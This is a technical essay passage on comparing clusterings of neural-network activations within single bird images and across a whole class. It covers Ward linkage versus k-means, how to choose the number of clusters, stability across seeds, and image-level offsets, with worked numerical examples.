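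The curve needs its own baseline because Bₖ is high for small k whatever the trees look like, since large clusters share many pairs by chance. With shuffled labels, its average is √(PQ)/N. For the 100-position example, this is 0.37, against an actual value of 0.73. Shuffling gives too low a baseline here for the same reason as before, so the trees of other images make a better reference. A few late merges can dominate the correlation because merge heights under Ward linkage grow with cluster size. Correlating the ranks of the heights reduces the influence of these merges.

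Cutting the reduced tree into k clusters also differs from cutting the full class tree, because the height that gives five clusters in one bird may give only two in another. A high curve shows that the trees divide an image in a similar order, but the cuts used to compute it may not all come from the same class clustering.

### Stability across random seeds

The class clustering may also vary with the random seed. If two k-means runs on the same pool with different seeds have an ARI of 0.8 within an image, there is little reason to expect the image clustering to agree with either run much better than that. Repeat runs therefore give a rough upper limit on agreement, to use alongside the chance baseline.

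Recent interpretability work measures this kind of stability mostly by comparing vectors. *Cluster Paths* does this for CRAFT, one of the concept methods used for comparison in the bird experiment. For each setting, it ran CRAFT with two seeds, paired the concepts by Hungarian matching, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles). This score was one of four criteria for choosing CRAFT's settings.

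Instead of this test, *Cluster Paths* reports how often an image keeps its cluster in each layer after a small change to the image. This requires no matching because the cluster centres stay fixed. On a network that classifies hair colour, shifting the image by up to 5% reduced this agreement to 81%, although accuracy stayed at 91%. Rotating it by up to 10° reduced agreement only to 92%. This measure would also work for class clusters of positions if one moves the label map with the image.

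Most of the other evidence on seeds concerns sparse autoencoders, in which each feature has a vector comparable to a cluster centre. Researchers commonly count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is above 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the fraction of features that have a match in another run, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable only if it has a match in every other run. Some studies require one-to-one matches, while others let several features share a match. The choice made almost no difference in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), where the two sets of matched features had an IoU of 0.978. It would matter more between clusterings with different K, where two halves of a split cluster can share a best match.

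Measured stability across seeds depends heavily on the number of features and on how similarities are averaged. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five autoencoders with 4,096 concepts each and found a mean similarity between runs of only 0.16, but the concepts that carried most of the activation matched almost perfectly. In a language model, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) matched 93.3% of features across seeds with a dictionary of 15, compared with about 30% reported for large dictionaries. A class clustering with ten clusters is closer in size to the small dictionary, so high stability across seeds would not be remarkable.

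The threshold of 0.7 doesn't transfer safely to cluster centres. Autoencoder vectors can point in any direction, and two unrelated ones are usually nearly perpendicular. But the blocks of a ResNet output no negative values, so cluster centres have no negative coordinates, and even unrelated ones can be fairly similar. Subtracting the overall mean first removes much of this similarity. Comparing the label maps with the ARI avoids the problem altogether.

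Ward linkage has no random starting point, so varying the seed doesn't test its stability. *DUNE* (2026), whose method also has no random starting point, repeats the construction three times on identical inputs. This checks the software but doesn't test how much the result depends on the data. A more demanding test would build two class trees from separate halves of the bird images, use each tree to label a third set of birds, and score the agreement between the two sets of labels.

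## How hierarchical clustering changes the comparison

Ward linkage has no random start, so any difference between clustering one bird image and clustering its whole class must come from the other images' vectors or from where the analyst cut the two trees. Trees also make it easier to compare clusterings with different numbers of clusters, because each cluster in a finer cut lies inside one cluster in a coarser cut. But Ward linkage weighs clusters by size, so a small feature that has its own cluster in one image may be merged into another cluster when the whole class is clustered.

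### How the tree grows

Agglomerative, or bottom-up, hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest linkage distance, records that distance as the height of the merge, and computes the new cluster's distance to each of the others. After n − 1 merges, all n vectors are in one cluster. The record of merges is the dendrogram, and undoing the last K − 1 of them gives K clusters. Some analysts cut the dendrogram at a chosen height instead. For one neuron in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, a cut anywhere between about 16 and 28 gives two clusters, and a cut at 15 gives three.

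The linkage rule defines the cost. For two clusters with n₁ and n₂ members and means μ₁ and μ₂, Ward's cost is

Δ = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖².

This is exactly how much the merge adds to the total squared distance from cluster means. If the old means are a distance d apart, the new mean is d·n₂/(n₁ + n₂) from μ₁ and d·n₁/(n₁ + n₂) from μ₂. The merge adds n₁ times the square of the first distance plus n₂ times the square of the second, which simplifies to the formula above. Ward linkage and k-means are therefore both designed to keep this total small, although Ward linkage never undoes a merge.

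Other rules use only distances between members. To measure the distance between two clusters, single linkage uses their closest pair of members, complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Single linkage would be a poor choice for the bird vectors, because the blended vectors in the enlarged grids can form a chain of small steps from sky to bird, which would join the two. With complete linkage, one unusual member can keep two similar clusters apart. Ward linkage needs Euclidean distances, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) suggests complete linkage for anyone who prefers cosine distance.

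### Nested cuts

Each of a tree's ten clusters always fits inside one of its five clusters, because five more merges turn the ten into the five. Two k-means runs with K = 5 and K = 10 don't guarantee this. For example, if six vectors lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a line, the best k-means solution with K = 2 is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. With K = 3 it is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, so the middle cluster contains a vector from each of the K = 2 clusters.

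Nesting can increase the total squared distance. If ties go to the leftmost pair, Ward linkage finds the same three clusters but must then merge two of them, giving {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. The total squared distance is 5.5, compared with 4 for k-means. The example also shows a small exception to the rule that Ward linkage gives the same result every time. Five pairs tie for the first merge because each would add the same, smallest amount of squared distance, so the tree can depend on the order in which the software lists the vectors. Exact ties between different activation vectors should be rare.

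In the bird example, the analyst can get around the mismatch between five image clusters and ten class clusters by merging clusters in the class tree until exactly five occur in a given photograph. If the photograph was in the pool, such a level always exists, barring ties. Each of the photograph's positions is a separate cluster at the bottom of the tree, and all of them are in one cluster at the top. Each merge either lowers the number of clusters present in the photograph by one or leaves it unchanged, so the count must pass through five. The level will differ between photographs, so this tests whether the class tree contains a matching division of each bird, not whether one class clustering matches them all.

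The analyst can also trace a disagreement to a particular merge. Suppose the class tree separates a bird's head from the background at 14 clusters but not at 13. The single merge between those levels must have joined them. With k-means, by contrast, going from K = 14 to K = 13 could shift every boundary at once.

### How a small feature can vanish

The size weighting in Ward's cost can make the two trees disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose each position vector is a single number, and a bird photograph has four uniform groups: the upper half of the sky at 0, the lower half at 1, the bird's body at 4 and a watermark at 6. Each sky half and the body cover 30 positions, and the watermark covers 10. The pool has 100 such photographs, but only two have the watermark, and the other 98 lack those ten positions. In the pool, each sky half and the body therefore have 3,000 members, while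 the watermark has 20.

| | Cost of merging the sky halves | Cost of merging body and watermark | Clusters at K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, Ward linkage | 15 | 30 | sky; body; watermark |
| Pool, Ward linkage | 1,500 | 79 | upper sky; lower sky; body with watermark |
| Image or pool, average linkage | 1 | 2 | sky; body; watermark |

In each row, the pair with the lower value merges first, because no other pair of groups has a lower one. In the single image, the two halves of the sky merge first, and the watermark is still a separate cluster at K = 3. In the pool, the watermark merges with the body first, so it is no longer a separate cluster at K = 3. As a result, the image clustering and the class clustering of a marked photograph have an adjusted Rand index of only 0.5, although both have three clusters and every vector has the same value in both.

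After pooling, merging the sky halves adds 100 times as much squared error as before, but merging the watermark into the body adds less than three times as much. When one cluster is much smaller than the other, the factor n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) is close to the smaller size and never exceeds it. Merging 20 watermark positions therefore can't add more than 20 times the squared distance between the cluster means, however large the body cluster becomes. If all 100 photographs carried the mark, every merge would add 100 times as much error and the order of merges would stay the same, so the order reverses here because the mark is rare. In this example, the watermark keeps its own cluster at K = 3 only if at least 43 of the 100 photographs carry it.

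Replacing Ward linkage with k-means would not help, because the best k-means solutions with K = 3 match Ward's for both the image and the pool. Average linkage is not affected by the group sizes here and keeps the watermark separate in both.

The same weighting also favours merging small groups with each other. The penalty for merging two rare groups of 20 positions is 10 times their squared distance, while the penalty for merging either one with a group of 3,000 is almost 20 times the squared distance. A rare group will therefore merge with another rare group before a large one, even if the other rare group is up to about 1.4 times as far away. The resulting cluster may contain small groups that have little in common.

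Size weighting might be one reason why class cluster 8 in the bird experiment combined watermarks with heads and eyes. It fits the watermarks better than the heads, which most bird photographs contain, and the fine detail that all these parts share could explain the cluster on its own. If the class tree showed that the watermark vectors joined the cluster late, and at a much greater distance from its mean than the eyes did, size weighting would be the more likely explanation.

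### Large classes and new images

The computation needed to build a tree grows with the square of the number of vectors. One bird on a 12 × 12 grid has 144 position vectors and 10,296 pairs. The 800 test birds have 115,200 vectors and 6.6 billion pairs, and storing one distance per pair takes about 53 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Storing the distances for the full 96 × 96 grids would take more than 200 terabytes, about a hundred times the memory of the machine that Boubekki and colleagues used. Software can avoid storing them, because Ward's criterion can be computed from the sizes and means of the clusters, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square. One round of k-means with K = 10 on the 12 × 12 grids requires 1.2 million distances.

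Large classes therefore usually need subsampling, which brings back the randomness that the tree had removed. Subsampling can also miss rare features, and the risk depends on how the sample is drawn. In the watermark example, drawing a tenth of the positions from all 100 photographs would miss the watermark entirely about 12% of the time, compared with 81% for drawing ten whole photographs.

Some methods reduce the computation without discarding vectors. *TopoMap* (2025), which groups test inputs by their features, describes BIRCH as a hierarchical method for larger data sets. BIRCH condenses the vectors into summaries, which an agglomerative method can then merge. *LAVA* (2023), which studies networks that assess eye images for Alzheimer's disease, uses Ward linkage with a constraint on which clusters may merge. For the positions in one photograph, a natural constraint would be to merge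 only neighbouring regions. The class tree could not follow this rule because positions in different photographs are not neighbours, so some disagreement between the per-example and per-class clusters would come from the constraint.

New images are also harder to assign to clusters, because the nearest-mean rule mentioned for the bird experiment can contradict the tree. Suppose a pool has ten vectors at 0, one at 4, one at 6 and ten at 9. Ward linkage merges 4 and 6, which raises the within-cluster sum of squares by 2, and then merges the pair with the vectors at 9. At K = 2, the vector at 4 therefore belongs to a cluster with mean 8.33, although it is closer to the other cluster's mean of 0. The nearest-mean rule would assign a new vector at 4 to that other cluster.

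Another option is to train a classifier on the clusters. Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning*, clustered the activations of a small network that reads handwritten digits, then trained a separate classifier to recognise members of each cluster. These classifiers were more accurate than ones trained on human-defined concepts, such as particular shapes within the digits. They attribute the higher accuracy to clustering itself, which groups vectors that already lie close together. High accuracy therefore shows that the labels carry over to new images, but not that the clusters are meaningful. Applying the chosen rule to the original images too would show how many labels it changes.

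### Comparisons with k-means and other algorithms

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, found a large difference between clustering algorithms, but they studied graph neural networks rather than networks that process photographs. A graph neural network processes nodes joined by links and computes a vector for each node, much as an image network does for each position. Their main test used a single artificial graph of 700 nodes, made up of 300 background nodes and 80 "houses" of five nodes each. The network classified each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as background.

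Magister and colleagues listed eight concepts that the houses should share, such as a bottom node on the side far from the link to the background. They pooled the node vectors, clustered them in each of five layers, and counted how many of the eight they could recognise among the clusters. k-means recovered between two and five, depending on the layer. Ward linkage and DBSCAN, which looks for tightly packed groups, recovered none in any layer. Their clusters grouped nodes from the same house instead of nodes of the same type so, in the terms of the bird experiment, they did not recur across examples.

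The number of clusters may explain the difference between k-means and Ward linkage. Magister and colleagues used ten clusters for k-means but read the number for Ward linkage off each layer's dendrogram. In the earlier example of three bird images, setting k-means to six clusters was enough to give each image its own. They attribute the success of k-means to its low variance within clusters, but this cannot account for the difference because Ward linkage minimises the same variance at each merge.

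Their other results are more mixed. They trained a decision tree to predict a node's type from its cluster alone. With Ward's clusters, its accuracy was 81% in the third layer and 95% in the fourth, compared with 96% in both for k-means. If each cluster had been either background or a whole house, accuracy could not have exceeded about 66%, because a house's five nodes are of three types, with at most two nodes of any one type. Many of Ward's clusters in those layers must therefore have separated the types, whether across houses or only within one. On another artificial graph, Ward linkage matched or beat k-means on this test in all four layers. However, the nodes nearest each cluster's centre had less similar surroundings, which differed by an average of 3 to 10 graph edits, compared with about 0.3 to 1.2 for k-means.

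The choice of algorithm seems to make less difference when dividing single images. *Latent Noise Segmentation* (2023) scored its segmentations of visual test figures with the adjusted Rand index. K-means matched or beat Ward linkage, which beat complete linkage. If this holds for photographs, the choice of algorithm may matter more for the class clustering than for the image clustering.

Uneven cluster sizes can be a weakness of hierarchical clustering. *TaxCE* (2026) grouped text vectors from user feedback and found that agglomerative clustering produced a few very large groups and many single items. Agglomerative clustering had a silhouette score of 0.27, compared with 0.32 for a version of k-means. The score is higher when vectors are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

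In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) chose agglomerative clustering after initial trials with k-means and DBSCAN. They used average linkage with a distance threshold on 24,000 vectors per layer from a model that controls robots. This gave almost 16,000 clusters on average, most of them tiny. After they reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions, the average fell to 26. The bird vectors have 896 dimensions in a standard ResNet18, so they could also split into many tiny clusters. Average linkage would protect a rare watermark from the size weighting, but it could leave many unusual vectors in clusters of their own.

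HDBSCAN builds a tree from the density of the vectors and can leave some vectors unassigned. On text, it had the highest silhouette score in *TaxCE*, 0.34. On activations, it can fail badly. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) applied it to a ResNet-50's activations for whole images. With the settings that Bäuerle and colleagues had recommended, it left 73–95% of the images unassigned. Other settings left fewer out. In a network that decodes radio signals, the settings that assigned the most samples put nearly all of them in one cluster. A two-dimensional map of those activations showed a continuous band ordered by signal quality. Ward linkage or k-means would have divided that band into as many clusters as the analyst requested.

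## How the number of clusters changes the comparison

Comparing an image clustering with a class clustering requires choosing two numbers of clusters, image K and class K. For the birds, Boubekki and colleagues chose 5 and 10 and gave no reason for either.

### Two numbers with different meanings

Image K is the number of regions in one photograph, while class K is the number of kinds of region in the whole class. A photograph of a gull over the sea has no branches or grass, but the class clustering needs groups for these too. With equal values, it would have to fit every background and every kind of bird into as many groups as a single photograph gets. Class K should therefore usually be larger, by an amount that depends on how often the class clusters recur:

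mean number of class clusters per image = class K × mean share of images in which a class cluster occurs.

The average number of class clusters per image equals the number of class clusters times the average fraction of images in which each occurs. Both equal the number of pairs of an image and a class cluster found in it, divided by the number of images. If ten class clusters each occurred in half of the images on average, the average image would contain five of them. If they occurred in 90%, it would contain nine, and five clusters computed from that image alone could not match them one to one.

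Unequal numbers of clusters lower some scores even when the two clusterings do not conflict. In the earlier example with 100 positions, every class cluster lay inside one of the image's own clusters, yet the adjusted Rand index (ARI) was only 0.52. Setting image K equal to class K would not solve this, because the relevant number is how many class clusters occur in the photograph, which varies between photographs.

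### Scoring every pair of cuts

Hierarchical clustering lets the analyst compare many pairs of cluster counts instead of relying on one arbitrary pair. After building each tree once, the analyst can cut the image trees and the class tree at every level, score every combination, and average the scores over the images. For each number of class clusters K, it also helps to record how many class clusters each image contains and how many images each class cluster appears in.

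The three invented bird images from the beginning have twelve vectors in all, few enough to show the whole procedure. The table gives the mean ARI for Ward linkage, excluding cuts that depend on how ties are broken. Two identical clusterings score 1, even where the formula gives 0/0.

| | Class K = 1 | Class K = 2 | Class K = 3 | Class K = 6 | Class K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, image K = 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
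| ARI, image K = 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ARI, image K = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Class clusters per image | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Images per class cluster | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the perfect scores are trivial, because two clusterings always agree if both have a single cluster or if both give every position its own cluster. A baseline that compares the clusterings of unrelated images reveals this, since it would also score 1 in both cases.

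With image K = 2, agreement is perfect at both class K = 3 and class K = 6, and the two results differ only in the last row. The number of class clusters per image stays at two when class K doubles, which shows that the extra clusters separate images from one another rather than splitting each image into finer parts.

The same can happen with real photographs. For the 800 test birds, a class K of 4,000 would be enough to give every image five clusters of its own. The class K at which clusters start to split by image depends on how much the vectors for the same part differ between images. At the maximum of 115,200 clusters, one for each position on every image's 12 × 12 grid, each cluster holds a single vector.

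Each cell of the table needs its own baseline, because chance agreement depends on both numbers of clusters. The image clusterings of other photographs can again provide this baseline, if they are cut at the same image K. The corrected scores then show whether agreement extends over a block of neighbouring cells or appears at only one pair. A block would be better evidence, since a single pair such as 5 and 10 might be a lucky choice.

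Reporting only the best cell in the table would exaggerate the agreement. With image K from 2 to 15 and class K from 2 to 50, the table has 686 cells, so the highest score is likely to be high partly by chance. Reporting the whole table avoids this. If a single pair of K values is needed, the analyst can choose it on half of the images and report its score on the other half.

### Silhouettes and the gap statistic

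Analysts more often settle on a single K with a criterion computed from the vectors. A common one is the silhouette, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, based on a comparison of a cluster's tightness with its separation from other clusters. For each vector i,

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

where a(i) is the mean distance from i to the other members of its cluster, and b(i) is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the vector fits its own cluster much better than any other, and a negative value means that another cluster would suit it better. Vectors that form a cluster by themselves get 0. The analyst averages s over all vectors for each K and takes the K with the highest average.

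In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) interpret single neurons. For each neuron, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop them to the active region, and group the crops by agglomerative clustering, using the silhouette to set the number of groups. They then propose concepts for each group. To test a concept, they generate images of it and measure the share that strongly activate the neuron. This share averaged 86% with clustering and 82% without it, so grouping the crops seems to help. They did not test other numbers of groups.

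The silhouette is undefined for K = 1, because b(i) requires a second cluster. Choosing K by silhouette therefore gives at least two clusters even for a neuron with a single function or a photograph of empty sky, unless a separate rule allows for one cluster.

Other criteria start from W_K, the total squared distance of the vectors from their cluster means. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe how W_K tends to fall as K grows, so its minimum is no help in choosing K. They attribute to "statistical folklore" the rule of looking for an elbow, the point where the decrease flattens. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap*, statistic, proposed, replaces this visual judgement with a comparison:

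Gap(K) = E*[log W_K] − log W_K.

E* is the average over artificial data sets without clusters, usually drawn evenly from a box that encloses the real vectors. A large gap means that K clusters fit the real data much better than they fit the artificial data. The usual rule takes the smallest K for which

Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K + 1) − s_(K+1),

where s_(K+1) allows for random variation among the artificial data sets. Unlike the silhouette, this rule can select K = 1.

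The artificial data make the gap less reliable when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the vectors are spread evenly along a diagonal line through 896 dimensions. They form no natural clusters, yet dividing them into ten clusters reduces W_K by 99%. The same division reduces W_K by less than 1% for artificial data that fill a box evenly in all 896 dimensions, so the gap keeps growing with K. Aligning the box with the main directions of the data solves the problem for a straight line, and R Documentation's *clusGap* lists a setting for the space in which the software draws the artificial data. But a curved band, like the one Tuononen and colleagues saw in their radio network, would still fill little of an aligned box.

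Choosing K by the same criterion for the image clustering and the class clustering doesn't guarantee that they will match. Suppose each position vector is a single number. A close-up of a bird has head positions at 0 and 1 and body positions at 4 and 5. A second photograph shows a distant bird at 2 and 3 against sky at 20 and 21. The average silhouette is highest at K = 2 for each photograph, and in the close-up the two clusters are head and body. It is also highest at K = 2 for the pooled positions, where it is 0.89, but those clusters are bird and sky. The whole close-up therefore falls into one class cluster, and its ARI is 0. At class K = 3, the best k-means solution separates head from body in the close-up, but its average silhouette is only 0.62 and it splits the distant bird between two clusters.

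A high average silhouette doesn't guarantee reuse either. For the twelve vectors in the table above, the average silhouette is 0.71 at class K = 3, where one cluster covers the bird in all three images, and 0.69 at class K = 6, where no cluster occurs in more than one image.

### Stable clusterings with the wrong K

A third approach chooses the K for which the clustering changes least when the data are altered. As von Luxburg (2010) describes in *Clustering stability*, one makes several versions of the data for each K by subsampling or adding noise, clusters each version, and averages the distance between the resulting clusterings. This average tends to grow with K even for data without clusters, so von Luxburg advises correcting for that growth before comparing values of K, for example by dividing the average by the one for artificial data without clusters. In her experience the correction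 often makes no difference, but she adds that nobody has studied this thoroughly.

The idea behind the method is that a wrong K forces the algorithm to make arbitrary choices. If four equal groups lie at the corners of a square and K is 2, the algorithm can cut the square horizontally or vertically, and small changes in the sample may decide which. With K = 5, it has to split one of the four groups, and the choice of group is arbitrary. With K = 4, it finds the same groups each time.

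This reasoning depends on the symmetry of the square. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál analysed algorithms that find the best possible solution given enough data. If that solution is unique, the clustering becomes stable as the sample grows, whatever K is. For example, points spread evenly over an interval have no clusters, but every K is stable because k-means has a unique best solution, which is to cut the interval into K equal pieces.

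In another of their examples, points are spread evenly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With K = 3, the algorithm has to split one interval, and both choices are equally good, so the result is unstable. If the second interval holds slightly more points than the first, splitting the second is always better, and K = 3 becomes stable even though the data still consist of two groups. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is not well suited to choosing the number of clusters, since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric.

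In her later overview, von Luxburg is more optimistic about k-means as people use it in practice. Ordinary k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in different solutions, more often when K is too large. For two well-separated groups on a line, K = 2 provably gives stable results if the starting centres are chosen suitably. With K = 3, k-means splits one group about half the time and the other group the rest of the time. She expects similar behaviour more generally if the data have around ten well-separated, compact groups rather than around a hundred.

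Even on this view, stability is unreliable when K is too small. In one of von Luxburg's examples, the data has three groups and K = 2. k-means nearly always merges the same two groups when all three are equal in size, so the result is fairly stable, but the merged pair varies between runs when one group has 60% of the points and the others have 20% each. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) also shows k-means giving stable results at K = 2 on data with three groups, two of them close together. A stable class clustering may therefore still merge parts of a bird that the image clusterings keep separate.

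Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) also point out that, without strong assumptions about the data, there is no guaranteed limit on how far the stability measured on a finite sample can be from its true value.

For a class clustering, measured stability also depends on whether the analyst resamples positions or whole images. In the three-image example, dropping one position from each image leaves the six clusters at class K = 6 intact, so the clustering looks stable even though each cluster belongs to a single image. Dropping all of image A leaves eight vectors in four tight pairs, and making six clusters from them requires splitting two pairs. At class K = 3, dropping image A doesn't change how images B and C are divided into sky, bird and leaves. Resampling whole images therefore comes closer to testing whether clusters are reused across images, but it would also count against a genuine but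 rare part, since dropping image C removes the only leaves.

### Measured effects of K

Boubekki and colleagues varied image K while testing how well their clusters locate objects. For each photograph, they took the cluster whose box best fitted an object's labelled box, and counted a success if the two boxes' intersection over union exceeded 50%. The table gives the success rates for ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The test photographs come from two editions of Pascal VOC and from COCO20k, a set of everyday scenes.

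| Photographs | Image K = 3 | Image K = 5 | Image K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 62.0% | 68.7% | 66.0% |
| VOC12 | 66.0% | 69.5% | 64.9% |
| COCO20k | 53.6% | 64.1% | 66.1% |

Five clusters (K = 5) work best on both VOC sets, while seven work best on COCO20k. COCO photographs tend to contain more and smaller objects, which would explain why they need more clusters. On the VOC photographs, a larger K probably breaks the main object into pieces. The VOC scores fall from K = 5 to K = 7 even though a larger K provides more candidates for the best fit.

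The pattern is similar for other networks. Boubekki and colleagues tested eight trained networks, including variants of the same design. K = 7 was best for seven of them on COCO20k, K = 3 for seven on VOC12, and K = 5 for six on VOC07. The exception on COCO20k was ViT-B/16, a larger transformer for which K = 3 was best on all three datasets. Boubekki and colleagues judge K = 5 best overall, and it has the highest average across all networks and datasets, at 61.3% compared with 58.7% for K = 3 and 57.8% for K = 7. But it was best in only 7 of the 24 combinations of network and dataset. A default of five is a reasonable compromise, but it will be too low for some photographs and too high for others, and the same is likely true within a class that includes both close-ups and wide scenes.

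Boubekki and colleagues also tested a ResNet18 trained on STL-10, the same kind of network as in the bird experiment. They clustered a photograph of a person in front of a car twenty times and averaged the results. The person blended into the objects behind with K = 5, but the outline was visible with K = 10. STL-10 has no class for people, and they suspect the extra clusters picked out the person by colour. If so, a larger K for the image can add divisions that reflect simple visual differences more than anything the network learned to recognise. Adding the same divisions to the class clustering would raise agreement without making the clusters more meaningful.

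*Clustering for Explainability* (Lambert, Soni and colleagues, 2024) also varied the number of clusters for single images, but grouped channels rather than positions. The experiments used a ResNet-50 variant whose last layer has 2,048 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, and photographs from eleven ImageNet classes. One method groups channels by their whole activation pattern over the grid, while the other uses only the position where each channel is most active. The table shows the average silhouette for k-means.

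| Basis of grouping | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 7 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pattern | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Position of the maximum | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

For the same layer and photographs, the silhouette score is highest at the smallest K under one method and at the largest K under the other. Lambert and colleagues recommend few clusters for the first method and many for the second, though their own choice of five was arbitrary.

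Neither trend is good evidence about the number of concepts. Lambert and colleagues reduce whole patterns to K − 1 dimensions before grouping them, so the vectors have two dimensions at K = 3 and eight at K = 9. The silhouettes in the first row therefore come from different spaces, and some of the decline may be due to the added dimensions. In the second row, the 2,048 maxima can lie at only 64 grid positions. If each occupied position had its own cluster, all members of a cluster would coincide and the silhouette would be close to 1. The silhouette therefore has to rise eventually as K grows, even if the channels form no natural groups.

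Lambert and colleagues also compared four algorithms at K = 5. For whole patterns, three had similar silhouette scores (0.64 for k-means, 0.62 for BIRCH and 0.61 for agglomerative clustering). The fourth, a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each group as a bell-shaped cloud, scored −0.03. For positions, the choice of algorithm made more difference than K did. The same three algorithms scored between 0.37 and 0.43 at K = 5, while k-means scored between 0.43 and 0.46 from K = 3 to K = 9. Lambert and colleagues report this comparison of algorithms only for K = 5 and refer readers to the project's code page for the full results.

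Neither study measured how the number of clusters affects the agreement between per-image and per-class clusterings. Boubekki and colleagues compared image clusters with labelled objects. Lambert and colleagues clustered only single images and name clustering within a class as future work.

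## Why differences between images can make the clusterings disagree

Two photographs of similar birds, one in sunshine and one in fog, can give position vectors that differ everywhere, on the bird as well as the sky. The image offset is the part of this difference that all positions in an image share. It doesn't affect an image clustering, because adding the same vector to every position doesn't change the distances between them. A class clustering also compares positions from different images, and the offset adds to the distances between those positions.

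### Variance within images and between them

Let xₘᵢ be the vector at position i of image m, x̄ₘ the mean of that image's nₘ vectors, and x̄ the mean of the whole pool. Then

Σₘ Σᵢ ‖xₘᵢ − x̄‖² = Σₘ Σᵢ ‖xₘᵢ − x̄ₘ‖² + Σₘ nₘ ‖x̄ₘ − x̄‖².

The proof writes xₘᵢ − x̄ as (xₘᵢ − x̄ₘ) + (x̄ₘ − x̄), squares it, and sums over all positions. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from an image's own mean sum to zero. Dividing by the number of positions shows that the total variance is the variance within images plus the variance between image means. Clustering a single image depends only on the variation within that image. K-means on the pool acts on both kinds of variation, so it will separate images rather than parts whenever that removes more squared distance.

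An invented example with one number per position shows the effect. In image 1, sky has the value 0 and bird has the value 2. Image 2 adds an offset of 5 to both, so its sky is 5 and its bird is 7. Each part fills half of its image. The variance within images is 1 and the variance between them is 6.25, or 86% of the total. The table gives the best k-means solution for the pooled images at K = 2, for this offset and two smaller ones. The last column gives that solution's ARI with each image's own division into sky and bird.

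| Offset | Variance between images | Class clusters at K = 2 | ARI in image 1 and image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | both skies; both birds | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 50% | sky of image 1; everything else | 1 and 0 |
| 5 | 86% | image 1; image 2 | 0 and 0 |

At an offset of 2, putting the bird of image 2 in its own cluster would be equally good. The class clustering recovers sky and bird at offsets up to about 1.46. Between about 1.46 and 2.73, it puts one part of one image in its own cluster, and above that it separates the images.

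Raising class K only partly restores consistency. With an offset of 5 and K = 3, the best solution splits one image into sky and bird and keeps the other as one cluster. With K = 4, the ARI is 1 in both images, but each cluster contains activations from only one image, as with six clusters in the earlier three-image example. Some methods discard clusters that come from only a few images.

A real class has hundreds of images, so the offsets take many values instead of two. Suppose they follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, along a direction perpendicular to the contrast c between sky and bird. Dividing the pool into sky and bird removes c²/4 of the variance. Dividing it into images with low and high offsets removes 2s²/π, or about 0.64s². The clustering therefore separates sky from bird if c is more than about 1.6 times s.

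The number of directions matters as much as the total variance. If the same offset variance s² is divided evenly among 100 independent directions, a cut along any one removes only a hundredth as much variance, and a contrast of 0.16s is enough. A large share of variance between images therefore doesn't by itself predict disagreement. Disagreement is more likely when much of that variance lies along a few directions, such as overall brightness.

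### Subtracting each image's mean

One remedy is to subtract each image's mean from its position vectors before pooling them. In the example, both images then have sky at −1 and bird at 1, so clustering with K = 2 recovers the two parts whatever the offset was.

Subtracting each image's mean works here because both images are half sky and half bird. An image's mean depends on its offset and its content, and subtraction removes both contributions. The next example has no offset. One photograph shows a distant bird and the other a close-up, with sky at 0 and bird at 2 in each.

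| Image | Part | Share of image | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant bird | sky | 90% | 0 | −0.2 |
| Distant bird | bird | 10% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Close-up | sky | 10% | 0 | −1.8 |
| Close-up | bird | 90% | 2 | 0.2 |

Before subtraction, clustering with K = 2 separates sky from bird perfectly. After subtraction, the best solution at K = 2 isolates one of the two small parts, and the best solution at K = 3 puts the large sky of one photograph in the same cluster as the large bird of the other. In the extreme case, where one photograph is all sky and the other is all bird, both end up at 0.

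If the bird takes up a share p of one image and q of another, subtraction moves the same part in the two images apart by |p − q|·c. This artificial offset replaces the original one, so subtraction is only worthwhile if the new offset is smaller. Bird photographs range from close-ups to distant shots in which the bird is tiny, so neither subtracting nor leaving the activations unchanged is safe without a check. Running the class clustering with and without subtraction would show how much the result depends on it.

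A more careful method would estimate the offsets and the clusters together, finding an image's offset by comparing its sky with other skies and its bird with other birds. But if an image had only one part, the method still couldn't distinguish an unusual offset from an unusual part.

Boubekki and colleagues divided each block's vector by its length before clustering the birds. This removes differences in scale, such as when one image's activations are a constant multiple of another's, but not a vector that all positions of an image share.

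### Evidence from real activations

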